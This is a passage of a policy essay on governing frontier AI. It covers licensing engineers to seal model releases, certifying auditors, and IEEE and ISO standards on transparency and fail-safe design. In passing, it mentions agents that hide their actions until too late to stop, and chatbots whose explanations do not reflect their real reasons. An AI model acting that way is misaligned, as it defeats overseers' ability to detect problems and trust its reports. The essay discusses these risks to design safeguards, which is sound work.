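The first premise fits the pandemic tools better than it fits a frontier model. Those tools were dangerous because their makers did shoddy work, but a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon may be excellent work and still be dangerous to release. Sharma wants a licence both to certify competence and to give its holder a veto over release. For frontier AI the veto matters more, because it could do a lot to prevent a dangerous release, while certifying competence does little.

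NSPE, coming from traditional engineering, similarly holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same licensing standards as Professional Engineers. *Licensure Exemptions*, a second NSPE policy, says states should abolish their exemptions for all engineers in charge of work that may affect public safety. NSPE (2014) had asked states to phase out the industrial exemption specifically. The licensing proposal depends on ending these exemptions. If they remain, a licence for AI engineers would leave out the staff of every frontier developer, just as the software licence left out nearly everyone who wrote software.

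BCS asks for less in *AI Regulation*, its report on a roundtable of engineers and academics that it held for the British government's Office for AI. The report lists certification of engineers and developers as a way to build public trust, on the premise that visible professional standards improve behaviour even when they are not legally required. One participant, Ibrahim Habli of the University of York, warned that certified people aren't always competent. He wanted professional bodies to issue practical guidance instead of more principles.

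Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that it is inconsistent for society to license many professions because their work is risky, but not the people who build systems to assist or replace those professionals. He would start by licensing developers of high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police, though he notes that earlier proposals to license computing professionals had seen little uptake. He also insists that companies need their own ethical obligations, because employers constrain what any developer can do.

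Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, linked to Sharma's article on his blog under the title *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024). He wrote that he could see the appeal of licensing, "but it never seemed feasible", and that he was not sure it was feasible now. His readers gave many reasons for doubt in the comments. Most are assertions by anonymous commenters, but several raise problems that the longer proposals do not resolve.

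### Knowledge and scope

The ACM's main objection in 1999 was that nobody could say what a competent software engineer had to know. The same doubt applies to AI. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar, has considered treating software engineers as professionals in malpractice cases, but he is sceptical about extending this to AI engineers because their field is new and has no agreed standards. Sharma replies that this is a reason to create a profession, since professions develop standards by starting with crude rules against the worst practices. AI already has some candidate standards, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and checking training data for bias. Sharma adds in an interview published by Fordham that a professional standard can accommodate several schools of thought, as it does in medicine.

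A licensing board could readily enforce minimum standards. An engineer who releases a model without testing it for dangerous capabilities has plainly failed to meet them. The board would find it harder to judge the case that most needs an answer, where a company ran the tests and its safeguards stop most dangerous requests but not all. Experts can disagree in good faith about whether that is enough. If the board accepts every view that has some scientific backing, the engineer who signs off on a release can choose whichever view permits it. To prevent this, the board would have to set a threshold itself, knowing that it might be wrong.

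Another difficulty is deciding who would need a licence. The ACM's task force asked which of a software project's designers, coders, testers and managers would need one, and whether someone who used a spreadsheet would count. One of Schneier's readers, a signal-processing engineer, wondered whether he would need an AI licence to write a filter for a motor. Sharma would let the licensing body define the scope so that the definition could change with the technology. That is sensible over the long run, but legislators would have to create a crime without knowing its limits.

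NSPE limits its demand to AI with a "direct impact" on public safety and mentions energy, water, healthcare and transport. That covers someone who installs an AI system in a water plant, but it may not cover the developer of the general-purpose model inside that system, who can argue that the model has no direct impact until somebody uses it.

A simpler approach is to license only the person who authorises the design, as civil engineering does. A frontier developer might need a handful of such people. This approach also answers the task force's complaint about having to hold a licence in every state where a company sells software. The task force reported fees of $80 to $200 a year, so fifty licences for one person would cost the employer at most $10,000 annually.

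### Relocation, capture and self-policing

A licence in one country might drive the work to another. One of Schneier's readers claimed that human cloning research moved to South Korea when the United States discouraged it, and argued that a national licence could not reduce the risk of human extinction while other nations had none. Sharma's closest reply, which is about innovation in general, is that the licence would restrict what companies sell but leave researchers free to make discoveries. A state can strengthen this reply by attaching the seal to the product, as the Texas power over goods used by the public does. A company could not then avoid the requirement by training its model abroad and selling it in the state. Even that would not stop a foreign developer from publishing its model's weights for anyone to download. A licence can therefore restrain companies that want lawful access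 to a market, including the leading American developers.

The next worry is capture, where the people a board regulates come to control it. Licensed professions have often used their boards to keep out competitors. Sharma accepts this as the most serious criticism, citing the limits on what nurse practitioners may do, and suggests barring practising engineers from the board or giving half its seats to people from other disciplines. The software debate shows that professional bodies have interests too. Several ACM Council members suspected in 1999 that engineering groups saw software as a source of licensing fees, and NSPE's members would gain standing if more work required a licence.

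A balanced licensing board is harder to assemble for frontier AI because the people who know most about these models work for a few companies, own shares in them or hope to work for them. The board might need their knowledge to judge test results, but might never revoke a licence if they held most of its seats. Sharma argues that licensing individuals favours competition more than licensing companies does, since a licensed engineer could leave and start a rival firm. That may hold for small AI products, but a licensed engineer who leaves a frontier developer still lacks the computing power to train a frontier model.

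AI developers might also fail to police themselves. Another reader pointed out that doctors and lawyers practise in communities that know them, whereas AI developers cluster in a few places and can work without meeting the public. Few outsiders would see an engineer's malpractice, so complaints would have to come from colleagues, and Sharma counts on them to report one another. A duty to report like the one in Texas would help, and so would an outside board with legal powers. But colleagues at a frontier AI company also own shares in it, and they would be reporting a launch that their whole team had worked towards.

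### When AI writes the code

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading labs and do a growing share of the research, but all these proposals assume that human engineers do this work. AI's growing role in research also undermines Sharma's view that engineers have the most control over how a model turns out. An exam in programming or statistics would test skills that candidates may seldom use at work.

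This change undermines the exam more than the seal. A Texas engineer must perform the work she seals or directly supervise the subordinates who do, and a board could extend that duty to AI agents. But direct supervision means something different when the agents make more changes in a day than a person could read in a month. The signer would have to rely on automated checks, and often on one AI system's assessment of another. She could honestly certify which checks ran and what she had examined herself, but a rule that required her to attest that she understood the whole system would lead to false statements.

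Automation also strengthens the case for a law requiring a named person to sign and take responsibility for a system before its release. When people wrote all the code, an investigator could ask the author of a faulty component why it worked as it did, but there may be nobody to ask if one AI agent wrote the component and another approved it. Requiring a signature would keep somebody answerable and give that person a reason to demand slower work or better records.

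### Sealing a frontier model

If a state forbade the release of any frontier model without a licensed engineer's seal, the manager who wants to launch a model on Monday despite its failed bioweapons test would need a licensed engineer to seal it first.

The law has to say who signs. The engineer who deploys the model publicly is a poor choice, because she may never have seen the full test results. The executive who decides on the launch may not be an engineer. The best candidate is the head of the team that tests for dangerous capabilities, because she has the evidence and can understand it. Her role would resemble the accredited "AI architect" that Ní Fhaoláin and Hines proposed, except that she would have a legal veto.

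She could certify that her team had run a specified set of tests on this exact version of the model, that the attached report was complete, and that the safeguards met a published threshold. The report would include any unresolved objections from staff. Such a statement would be useful and possible to check. She should not have to certify that the model is safe. The ACM was right in 1999 that nobody could honestly promise that about software, and this is even more true of a system whose developers cannot fully predict its behaviour.

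If the threshold required safeguards to block dangerous requests reliably, she would have to refuse in the Monday case. The company could not avoid her refusal by rewriting its own safety policy on Friday, as it could under the ACM's Code, because the board would control the threshold. Someone would have to write the threshold, and ACM members would have little reason to object to that work, since under Principle 3.7 of their Code they are already expected to see that such standards exist.

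The seal would apply to one version of a model, but developers adjust their models and safeguards after release, sometimes to fix problems that the tests revealed. Texas treats altering a sealed document without notifying the responsible engineer as misconduct. An AI rule could require developers to notify the engineer of every change and to get a new seal for any change that might make the model more dangerous. If the rule required a new seal for each small correction, companies would put off improving their safeguards.

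Only the state board could revoke the engineer's licence, either after a complaint or on its own initiative. Revocation would not by itself withdraw a model that was already public. The Texas board can ask a court for an injunction against anyone who violates the engineering act. An AI law would need a similar power, so that a court could order a company to stop if it launched without a valid seal. The board would also need the right to see test results, because neither it nor a court could judge a seal without the evidence behind it.

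If the head of testing refuses to sign, the manager could still ask a more accommodating licensed colleague, who might agree. The law could require the company to record every refusal and show it to the next person it asks. Anyone who then sealed the model would know that a qualified colleague had found it dangerous, and in Texas that knowledge would make misconduct much easier to prove.

The signer would also face financial pressure. Suppose that one breach in ten comes to light, as in the earlier illustration of a society's rule, but that every signer now holds a licence and the board takes up every case. If revocation would cost her $500,000, a false seal has an expected cost of $50,000, twenty times the figure for the society. That is a much stronger deterrent, but shares worth several hundred thousand dollars a year could still outweigh it if the launch raised their price. Revocation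 might also cost her less than $500,000, because under a law that licensed only signers she could keep working at the company in another job. Licensing everyone who builds AI would make revocation a harsher penalty, but it would bring back all the difficulties of scope. The simpler remedy is to forbid signers to hold their employer's shares.

Liability would add to the cost. Knight and Leveson's task force noted in Communications of the ACM that American courts had refused to recognise malpractice by software engineers, partly because they were unlicensed. A licence would end that protection. The task force feared that juries and insurers would then decide what good engineering was, and reported insurance premiums of up to $50,000 a year in some professions. Sharma welcomes the change, expecting employers to pay the premiums and then avoid giving orders that might lead to a claim. This is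 more persuasive for ordinary products than for a model that might contribute to mass deaths. No individual policy could cover that damage, so prevention would depend mostly on the veto and the threat of losing the licence.

### Licensing the auditors

A state could avoid several of the problems above by licensing outside auditors instead of a developer's own staff. The industrial exemption covers people who work on their employer's products and do not offer engineering services to the public, so licensing law already tends to apply to outside consultants. Far fewer people audit frontier models than build them, and they are easier to identify. An auditor also need not own shares in the company. Auditors who examine several developers would learn which practices are normal, and the missing body of knowledge might accumulate this way.

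Illinois has created a demand for AI auditors. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. A bad auditor could do real harm by giving a dangerous developer a clean report, so companies, officials and the public will need a way to tell which auditors are competent.

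The IEEE's CertifAIEd programme already trains and authorises assessors, who judge AI systems against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. These voluntary credentials show that a computing society can run a qualification for AI assessors. But an assessor who can tell whether a hiring system treats women unfairly may know nothing about testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The IEEE would need a separate credential for auditing frontier models, with examiners who had done that kind of testing.

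Auditors have a conflict of interest because the company they examine usually pays them. Sharma cites Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, to explain why accountants must serve the public as well as their client. The example also counts against relying on a licence, because Enron's auditors were licensed accountants at a leading firm and still approved its misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Licensed auditors of frontier AI would need similar supervision, and preferably someone other than the developer would choose them.

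Another weakness of an annual audit is its timing. It can reveal that a developer skipped its tests in March, but by then the model may have been public for months. An audit therefore complements a seal at release but cannot replace it. It could check whether the signer's statements were true, which would raise the chance of detecting a false seal. In the illustration above, raising that chance from one in ten to one in two would increase the expected cost of a false seal from $50,000 to $250,000 with the same penalty.

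The ACM or the IEEE could design a certificate for frontier auditors during 2027, without waiting for a state to create a licence. Candidates would take a practical exam in which they test a real model and defend their findings, and they would have to disclose their financial ties. They would have a reason to take this exam that the software exam never gave them, because developers covered by the Illinois law will have to hire auditors. Insurers might add to that demand. At the BCS roundtable, a consultant on farm robots said that the robots' safety measures seem to be driven by what the insurance industry will accept. If insurers charged developers higher premiums for using auditors without the certificate, developers would have a reason to hire certified auditors long before a legislature required it.

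## Technical standards from the IEEE

An auditor needs written requirements to check a developer against, and the IEEE's greatest strength is writing them. It maintains its Wi-Fi and Ethernet standards, and since 2016 it has authorised a series on the ethics and safety of autonomous systems, numbered from 7000. These standards cover organisations and products, so they could apply to a frontier developer even if the manager who approves a release belongs to no professional society. But companies don't have to follow them unless something else requires it.

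### From proposal to approval

IEEE SA produces three kinds of document. According to its *IEEE Standards Development Process* (2022), a standard contains mandatory requirements, a recommended practice sets out the procedures the IEEE prefers, and a guide suggests alternatives without clearly recommending any. A standard's requirements are mandatory only for companies that want to claim they comply with it.

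A project begins when a standards committee, typically part of one of the IEEE's technical societies, sends the Standards Board a request that states the scope, purpose and need. The board's New Standards Committee reviews the request. If the board approves it, a working group has four years to finish, a deadline the board can extend. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires meetings to be open to all interested parties and participants to disclose their employer and other affiliations. In some projects people take part as individuals, and in others companies, universities and government bodies take part with one vote each.

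The draft then goes to a ballot. Anyone with an interest can join the balloting group before voting opens, either as a member of IEEE SA or by paying a fee. Voters classify themselves, for example as producers, users or general interest, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. At least 75 per cent of the group must return a ballot, and fewer than 30 per cent of the returned ballots may be abstentions. The draft passes if 75 per cent of those who vote yes or no approve it, but a "no" counts only if the voter gives reasons. The working group must try to resolve each objection, and voters see any substantive change before the draft goes to the board for final approval.

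These thresholds give a minority a lot of power. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of IEEE 7000, lists 77 people in that standard's balloting group. If all of them had voted yes or no, 20 objections would have blocked the draft, and a single category could have held 25 places. The one-third limit therefore stops AI developers from passing a standard by themselves but not from blocking one. Twenty safety researchers in a group that size could block a weak standard in the same way. A blocked draft usually goes back for changes, so objectors on either side are more likely to win a compromise than to end the project.

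IEEE SA estimates that drafting a standard takes from six months to more than three years, and the ballot from six months to more than a year. IEEE 7009, the standard on fail-safe design, took nearly seven years. The board authorised it in June 2017, a year before OpenAI published its first GPT model, and approved it in May 2024. The original authorisation was due to expire at the end of 2021. Nearly all of the seven years passed before the ballot began. *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, an introduction to the standard's evidence base by Wallace, the working group's chair, gives the ballot dates as November 2023 to March 2024.

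A frontier developer can release several generations of models in the time it takes to develop a standard. A standard that prescribed particular test questions would probably be obsolete by the time it was published, but one that prescribed how to run and report a test could last longer if someone else kept the questions up to date.

### IEEE 7000 and the design process

IEEE 7000, approved in June 2021, describes how an organisation can build ethical values into a product from the start. *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into the Design Process*, an article in In Compliance Magazine, illustrates the need with a hospital that sent a robotic device, instead of a doctor, into the room of a patient named Quintana. The article suggests that a location sensor could have alerted his family first, so they could ask that the device give him only minor news. Designers who had consulted patients'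 families might have thought of this before the hospital bought the device.

The standard sets out five processes, which the developer of a frontier model might apply as follows. The developer describes how people will use the model and in what setting. It then asks the people affected which values matter to them and ranks the answers. For a model with extensive knowledge of biology, those people include anyone who could die in an epidemic, whether or not they ever use the model. The developer turns the ranked values into requirements, such as safeguards that block requests for help with making a pathogen, and designs the system around the risks to those values. Under the fifth process, it keeps stakeholders informed about what it has done.

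The most useful feature for safety is traceability, a record that links each value to a requirement and each requirement to a part of the design. If a company relaxed a requirement so that it could launch a model that had failed its bioweapons test, the record ought to show which value the old requirement had protected. An auditor could then ask who changed the requirement and why.

However, IEEE 7000 leaves the ranking of values to the organisation. Its introduction recommends that top managers take part and accept responsibility for the product. This is sensible for a hospital robot, but at a frontier developer it gives the decision to people with a great deal to gain from a launch. ISO/IEC/IEEE also acknowledge that the standard contains no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. About two pages deal with control over AI systems, but they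 are in an informative annex, so a company can ignore them and still comply.

A method that starts from a specified context of use is also a poor fit for general-purpose models. A team can visit the hospital where its robot will work, but a chatbot's developers cannot visit every setting in which millions of people will use it, and attempts to make a weapon with it would be especially hard to observe.

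### Trying IEEE 7001 on a frontier model

IEEE 7001, on transparency, is easier to test because it uses a scale. It was published in March 2022 and covers software as well as robots (AI Standards Hub, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*). Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft they helped write in *IEEE P7001*. The draft defines transparency as giving a stakeholder information that is honest, relevant to the causes of what a system did, and in a form the stakeholder can understand.

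The draft sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. An assessor checks whether a system has the feature that a level requires. For accident investigators, a robot reaches level 1 with a device that records the situation around an accident, and level 2 with a time-stamped log of its inputs, commands and actions. At level 3 the log must also include the robot's high-level decisions and follow an existing standard. At level 4 it also includes the reasons for those decisions, and at level 5 the designers supply tools for visualising the log.

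Winfield and colleagues apply the scale to RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear that talks through a chatbot and sees through cameras. The scale also works for the model due for release on Monday, if the robot levels are adapted to software and the company is willing to open its records to each group.

| Group | What the developer could show | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual and an interactive guide | 1 and 2 |
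| General public | The chatbot identifies itself as an AI at the start | 1 |
| Safety certifiers | A description of the model and of how the company tested it | 2 |
| Accident investigators | Time-stamped logs of prompts, answers and actions | 2 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | A written assessment of ethical risks | 2 |

The model would easily comply with IEEE 7001 despite having failed its bioweapons test, because the standard measures how much people can find out about a system, not how safe it is. It would comply even with a much worse score, since the draft requires only level 1 for one group, which a user manual would satisfy. Winfield and colleagues warn that a claim of compliance alone would mislead people, and they want each claim to give the level for every group.

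The standard would be better at catching concealment. To reach level 2 for certifiers, the company must give them an honest description of how it validated the model. A manager who left out the failed test could not truthfully claim that level. Higher levels may require source code, the materials needed to repeat the tests and, for systems that learn, details of the training data. A frontier developer would resist handing these over, partly with good reason, since a full set of bioweapons questions and answers is itself dangerous. Winfield and colleagues recognise that transparency often conflicts with security and privacy.

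Language models also complicate the level 3 test for users, which was meant to be hard. A robot must be able to answer the question "why did you just do that?", which was beyond most robots in 2021. A chatbot answers it fluently, but its answer may have little to do with what caused its behaviour. Such an answer would not meet the draft's definition of transparency, but an assessor who only checked that the function existed would still award the level. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model, so a wrongly awarded level could do harm.

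If the developer publishes the model's weights, the score for accident investigators applies only to the copy on the developer's own servers, because anyone running another copy can turn off the logs.

The working group deliberately excluded artificial general intelligence and expected to update the standard if necessary. It also intended IEEE 7001 as an umbrella for more specific standards, such as one for self-driving cars. A version for frontier models could set a minimum level for each group, so a manual alone would no longer be enough, and could require evidence that a model's explanations match its reasons.

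### IEEE 7009 and systems that misbehave

A fail-safe mechanism brings a system to a safe state when something goes wrong. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a mine-inspection drone that retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal. An AI agent might instead stop work, lose access to its tools and hand the task to a person. IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024), which is free to read, gives developers specific methods and tools for building such mechanisms.

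The drafters had physical machines largely in mind. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022) attributes failures to environmental stresses, worn components and a system's inadequate model of its surroundings. An AI model that helps a novice make a pathogen has done what its user asked and has not failed in any of these ways. A fail-safe mechanism would activate only if the developer had defined such help as a failure and built something to detect it.

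IEEE 7009 is a better fit for an agent that loses track of its instructions and starts deleting files, because the developer can specify a safe state and test whether the agent reaches it. Something still has to detect the problem, though, and an agent that hides what it is doing may look normal until it is too late to stop it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a report on functional safety, describes a helpful option: using safety functions that contain no AI to protect equipment that an AI controls. For a frontier agent, this could mean a fixed limit on which files and accounts it can reach, enforced by ordinary software that the agent cannot persuade.

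The original plan for IEEE 7009 was more ambitious. It included procedures for measuring and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong, according to StandICT.eu, a European catalogue of standards. IEEE SA's summary of the published standard does not mention this scale. A scale would matter to buyers and regulators because a developer can truthfully say that its agent has an off switch without knowing how often the switch works.

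P7009.1, a follow-up project that the board authorised in November 2024, comes closest to the problem of losing control of an AI system. According to IEEE SA's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, it will define capabilities for intervening when a system in operation behaves anomalously. On the usual four-year schedule, it is due by about the end of 2028. The search terms that Wallace lists for its evidence base include "near miss", "root cause analysis" and "learn from incident", which come from industries that improve by studying their accidents. Frontier developers could learn a lot from those industries, but this method works only if people can recover from the first serious accident.

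How to assure the safety of autonomous systems is also unresolved, according to a 2026 report that Farrell and colleagues wrote after a workshop of 30 specialists. Its 11 case studies are mostly about robots and vehicles, which do a narrower range of tasks than a general-purpose model.

### New projects on large models and agents

The IEEE is writing many standards for large models, mostly about making them useful in particular industries. On 12 February 2026 the board approved 53 new projects, according to a list from IEEE SA (2026). Eight mention large models or AI agents in their titles. Three of these concern agents in industry, and the others cover audio models, logistics, materials research, conversational applications and managing food waste in schools. None of the 53 titles refers to dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The board meets several times a year, so this list is a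 sample, but it gives an idea of what people ask the IEEE to standardise.

Two of the projects could still be useful for safety. P3953 concerns the "safety, reliability, and explainable deployment" of conversational applications that use large language models, so its requirements may fall on a company that builds a customer-service bot rather than on the developer of the underlying model. P3945.2 covers the interfaces through which industrial agents reach tools and data. *From Determinism to Delegation*, a 2026 paper on software engineering with AI agents, recommends strict limits on an agent's permissions, isolated environments for running its code and human approval before destructive actions. An interface standard is a natural place to require such limits on permissions, and companies would have a commercial reason to adopt it if it also helped their agents work together.

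At the same meeting the board approved three finished documents on large or general-purpose models. One covers platforms for managing specialised language models, and another covers models in smart homes. The third, IEEE 7014.1, is a recommended practice on the ethics of general-purpose AI that acts as a partner and imitates empathy. It shows that the IEEE can address a risk from general-purpose AI in particular when enough volunteers want to. A project on testing for dangerous capabilities would need a similar group of volunteers, including people who have run such tests.

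### Certifying a system

Certification lets an outsider confirm that a system meets stated criteria. In the IEEE's CertifAIEd programme, authorised assessors judge systems on matters such as bias and privacy. IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0* explains that the IEEE combined the programme's criteria with those of VDE, a German technical association, and Positive AI, a French initiative, to create a broader European scheme. IRT SystemX, a French research institute, also took part.

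The Joint Specification grades a system under six headings: whether people can oversee and overrule it, how robust and safe it is, how it handles personal data, how open it is to inspection, whether it treats different groups fairly, and how it affects society and the environment.

Its sponsors want it to become the basis of an "AI Trust label", and they designed it to follow the EU AI Act. A German national initiative, MISSION KI, has used it in developing its own quality and testing standards. The sponsors have also given the document to the IEEE's P8000 working group to turn into a formal standard.

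Grades give a buyer more information than a pass does. A hospital can look for a high grade on privacy, while a bank may care more about discrimination. For catastrophic risk, though, grades have a serious drawback, because good results under five headings can make a poor one under the sixth look acceptable. A model that gives substantial help with a bioweapon should not receive a trust label for protecting its users' data. The P8000 group could prevent this by adding a minimum for robustness and safety that every system must meet, and by defining that minimum for general-purpose models.

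A certificate also applies to one version of a system, so a label, like an engineer's seal, would need rules about which changes to the system require a new assessment.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

The IEEE states in every standard that use of the standard is "wholly voluntary", that it does not guarantee safety, and that complying with it does not amount to complying with any regulation. Standards become compulsory in practice when other institutions adopt them. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) lists treaties, national mandates, government procurement and market incentives among the ways this happens.

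The most direct way to give an IEEE standard legal force is to cite it in law. A legislature can order companies to meet a named standard, or a regulator can accept compliance as proof that a company has met a more general duty. California's SB 53 is weaker. It requires large frontier developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they approach incorporating national and international standards, but it doesn't require them to adopt any. It does require them to comply with their own frameworks, so a developer that commits to an IEEE standard in its framework could turn a voluntary document into a legal obligation. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise little, unless customers or officials press it to promise more.

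Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments that regulate products must generally base their rules on any relevant international standards. IEEE 7000 became an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard through a fast-track procedure in November 2022, which strengthens the case for treating it as a relevant international standard. Governments can still depart from an international standard that would be ineffective for their purpose.

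A government department can write a standard into its contracts without a new law. NATO's catalogue of standards has an entry for IEEE 7000, the *IEEE Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design*. The entry doesn't bind suppliers, but it makes the standard easy for officials to find and cite. A defence ministry could require a model to meet level 3 for accident investigators under IEEE 7001 before buying it, and a developer that wanted the contract would have to build the logs that level requires. The developer might then offer the same logs to everyone, since maintaining two versions costs money. Buyers have less influence over tests for dangers that mainly threaten other people, and may not think to ask for such tests.

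Insurers can use standards similarly, by charging less to companies that comply. They need evidence that compliance reduces claims, which they have for electrical fires, but nobody has comparable data on disasters caused by frontier models. So insurance is more likely to promote standards against frequent, moderate losses, such as the corruption of a client's records by an agent.

A court can also give weight to a standard when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. In a well-known 1932 case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm, and a US federal appeals court held the tugs' owners liable because they had not provided working radios, which would have picked up the weather warning. Most tug owners did not provide them either, so the case shows that following industry custom is not a complete defence. A published standard can help a plaintiff show what a careful developer would have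 done, even if the defendant never agreed to follow it. If an IEEE standard called for a failed bioweapons test to be repeated independently and the manager launched without doing so, the manager's employer would have to explain why to a jury. However, someone must first suffer harm and then trace it to the model.

Without these institutions, the commercial pressure that spread Wi-Fi would do little for frontier safety, because a developer that skips a bioweapons test has a product that works just as well for almost every customer. Cihon similarly thinks existing market forces are too weak to spread standards for fundamental research and other work far from any sale. That would include a model that a company keeps for its own use, because it has no buyer who could demand compliance.

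### Europe, ISO and the frontier developers

European standards bodies have a legal advantage that the IEEE lacks. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations, to write standards for the EU AI Act. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the act that the standard covers. A company may use another method but must then show that the method is good enough. The IEEE cannot issue a standard with this effect by itself. Its best option is to persuade the European bodies to use its text, which helps explain why it designed the Joint Specification around the act.

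ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, has the different advantage that outside auditors can certify a company against it, as they already do for information security. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records an organisation uses to manage its AI work. *From Determinism to Delegation* describes it as complementary to the IEEE 7000 series, because it emphasises accountability and records of decisions while the IEEE series turns people's values into technical requirements.

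| | IEEE 7000 series | ISO/IEC 42001 | European standards for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves them | Individuals or organisations that join the ballot | National standards bodies | National standards bodies in Europe |
| What they cover | Mostly the design and features of a system | How an organisation manages AI | Duties set by the act |
| Legal effect | None until a law, contract or court supplies it | The same | Presumption of compliance once cited |

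None of the three yet settles whether a developer should release the Monday model. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check that the company has a procedure for assessing risks and follows it, but the company mostly decides how much risk to accept. The Commission's 2023 request to the European bodies covered high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Until a European standard exists for general-purpose models, their developers can rely on a code of practice that independent experts drew up for the Commission.

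Frontier developers have shown some interest in ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification. The certificate helps developers sell to large businesses, whose purchasing departments recognise ISO numbers. The IEEE's AI standards have no equivalent certificate for a whole company, and a developer can follow these standards without announcing it, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether any developer does. Cihon found in 2019 that the leading AI research organisations were "conspicuously absent" from standards work at both the IEEE and ISO, although some of them shared his concerns about risk. He noted that OpenAI's charter did mention sharing research on standards, but in a future when the company would publish less of its other work.

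To avoid the slow start of a formal project, Cihon also suggested that a smaller group write a specification first and then transfer it to a standards body, as the IEEE and its European partners did with the Joint Specification. Frontier developers and the outside organisations that test their models could do this for tests of dangerous capabilities. Their document could specify how hard testers must try to get past a model's safeguards, who repeats a failed test and what the published result must include. A regulator could set the pass mark, so that the balloting group avoids the argument most likely to block the draft. Going by IEEE SA's estimates, a group that started with a nearly finished text might need about a year to get it approved.

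## Policy statements and advice to governments

The IEEE could specify how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but a regulator would still have to choose the pass mark, and a computing society can advise it on that choice. Societies can also tell legislators which laws they think AI needs. Such advice could affect even a frontier developer that employs no society members. The ACM, the IEEE, BCS and AAAI have all published views on AI policy, but the best-known calls to slow development of the most advanced systems have come from outside the societies, including one in July 2026 from employees of the frontier developers.

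### Who speaks for a society

The ACM says it has three policy bodies: a Technology Policy Council that coordinates the work worldwide, a committee that deals with governments in the United States, and another for policy-makers in Europe. It announced the council in 2019 as a central point of contact with governments, according to Biometric Update's *ACM launches Technology Policy Council to guide advocacy efforts*.

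Subcommittees of ACM's US Technology Policy Committee draft its statements. Any ACM member in good standing may join a subcommittee as a nonvoting member with the chair's approval. The full committee comments on each draft, and then its Executive Committee and ACM's management must both approve the text. ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025) give the Executive Committee five regular members, plus ex officio members who include ACM's chief executive and president. The procedures do not provide for a vote by ACM's 103,000 members.

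At the IEEE, the Board of Directors approves positions for the whole organisation. IEEE's *Policy Positions* (2026) states that smaller units may speak within their own field or region, provided they do not contradict the Board. IEEE-USA uses this freedom most visibly on AI. One of its volunteer committees must approve a draft, which then goes to a vice-president, a government relations council, a communications review and finally IEEE-USA's own board. IEEE-USA's *Policy Positions* tells readers not to attribute its statements to the IEEE as a whole. They therefore represent an organisation of nearly 150,000 American members, out of 533,000 across the IEEE.

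These stages give objectors several chances to soften a text, but the process need not be slow if a society already has a position to draw on. The White House asked for comments on national AI priorities on 26 May 2023, and IEEE-USA's reply, *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is dated 7 July.

### What charity law and the members allow

American tax law lets the societies lobby more than their caution suggests. The ACM, the IEEE and AAAI are charities, so they may not support or oppose candidates for office, but they may lobby for or against bills as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of what they do. A charity can replace this vague test with a spending limit of 20 per cent of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes each year, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest,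 up to a ceiling of $1 million. If AAAI spent $5 million in a year, it could devote $400,000 of that to lobbying, while the ACM and the IEEE spend enough to reach the ceiling.

These limits don't apply to much of what societies do, such as publishing a balanced study, answering a legislative committee's written request for advice or commenting on an agency's proposed rule. A society could therefore lawfully campaign for a bill that forbids the release of any model that fails a bioweapons test, and name the companies that oppose it. IEEE-USA already lobbies Congress on AI, according to IEEE's *Related Initiatives & Committees*. The ACM is more reserved, describing its American committee's work as "entirely non-partisan and apolitical" and its policy resources as technology-neutral. Charity law requires the ACM to stay out of elections but allows it to take a position on a technology.

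Disagreement among members is a bigger obstacle. In a survey AAAI ran for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research, 70 per cent of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. If AAAI had called for such a pause, it would have contradicted most respondents. But 82 per cent wanted public control of any privately developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. AAAI's members may disagree on other questions, but that is a poor reason for it to stay silent on a proposal with that much support.

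The survey is only a rough guide to what AAAI's members think. Its 475 respondents, 67 per cent of them mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, chose which topics to answer questions on. It also predates the advances of the past year and a half, which may have changed some members' views on a pause.

### The ACM's principles and briefs

In June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the ACM's global council published eight principles for generative AI. Four were new and dealt with limits on deployment, intellectual property, people's control over their personal data, and public records of a system's errors. The other four came from an earlier ACM statement on algorithms and covered transparency, auditing, environmental impact, and security and privacy.

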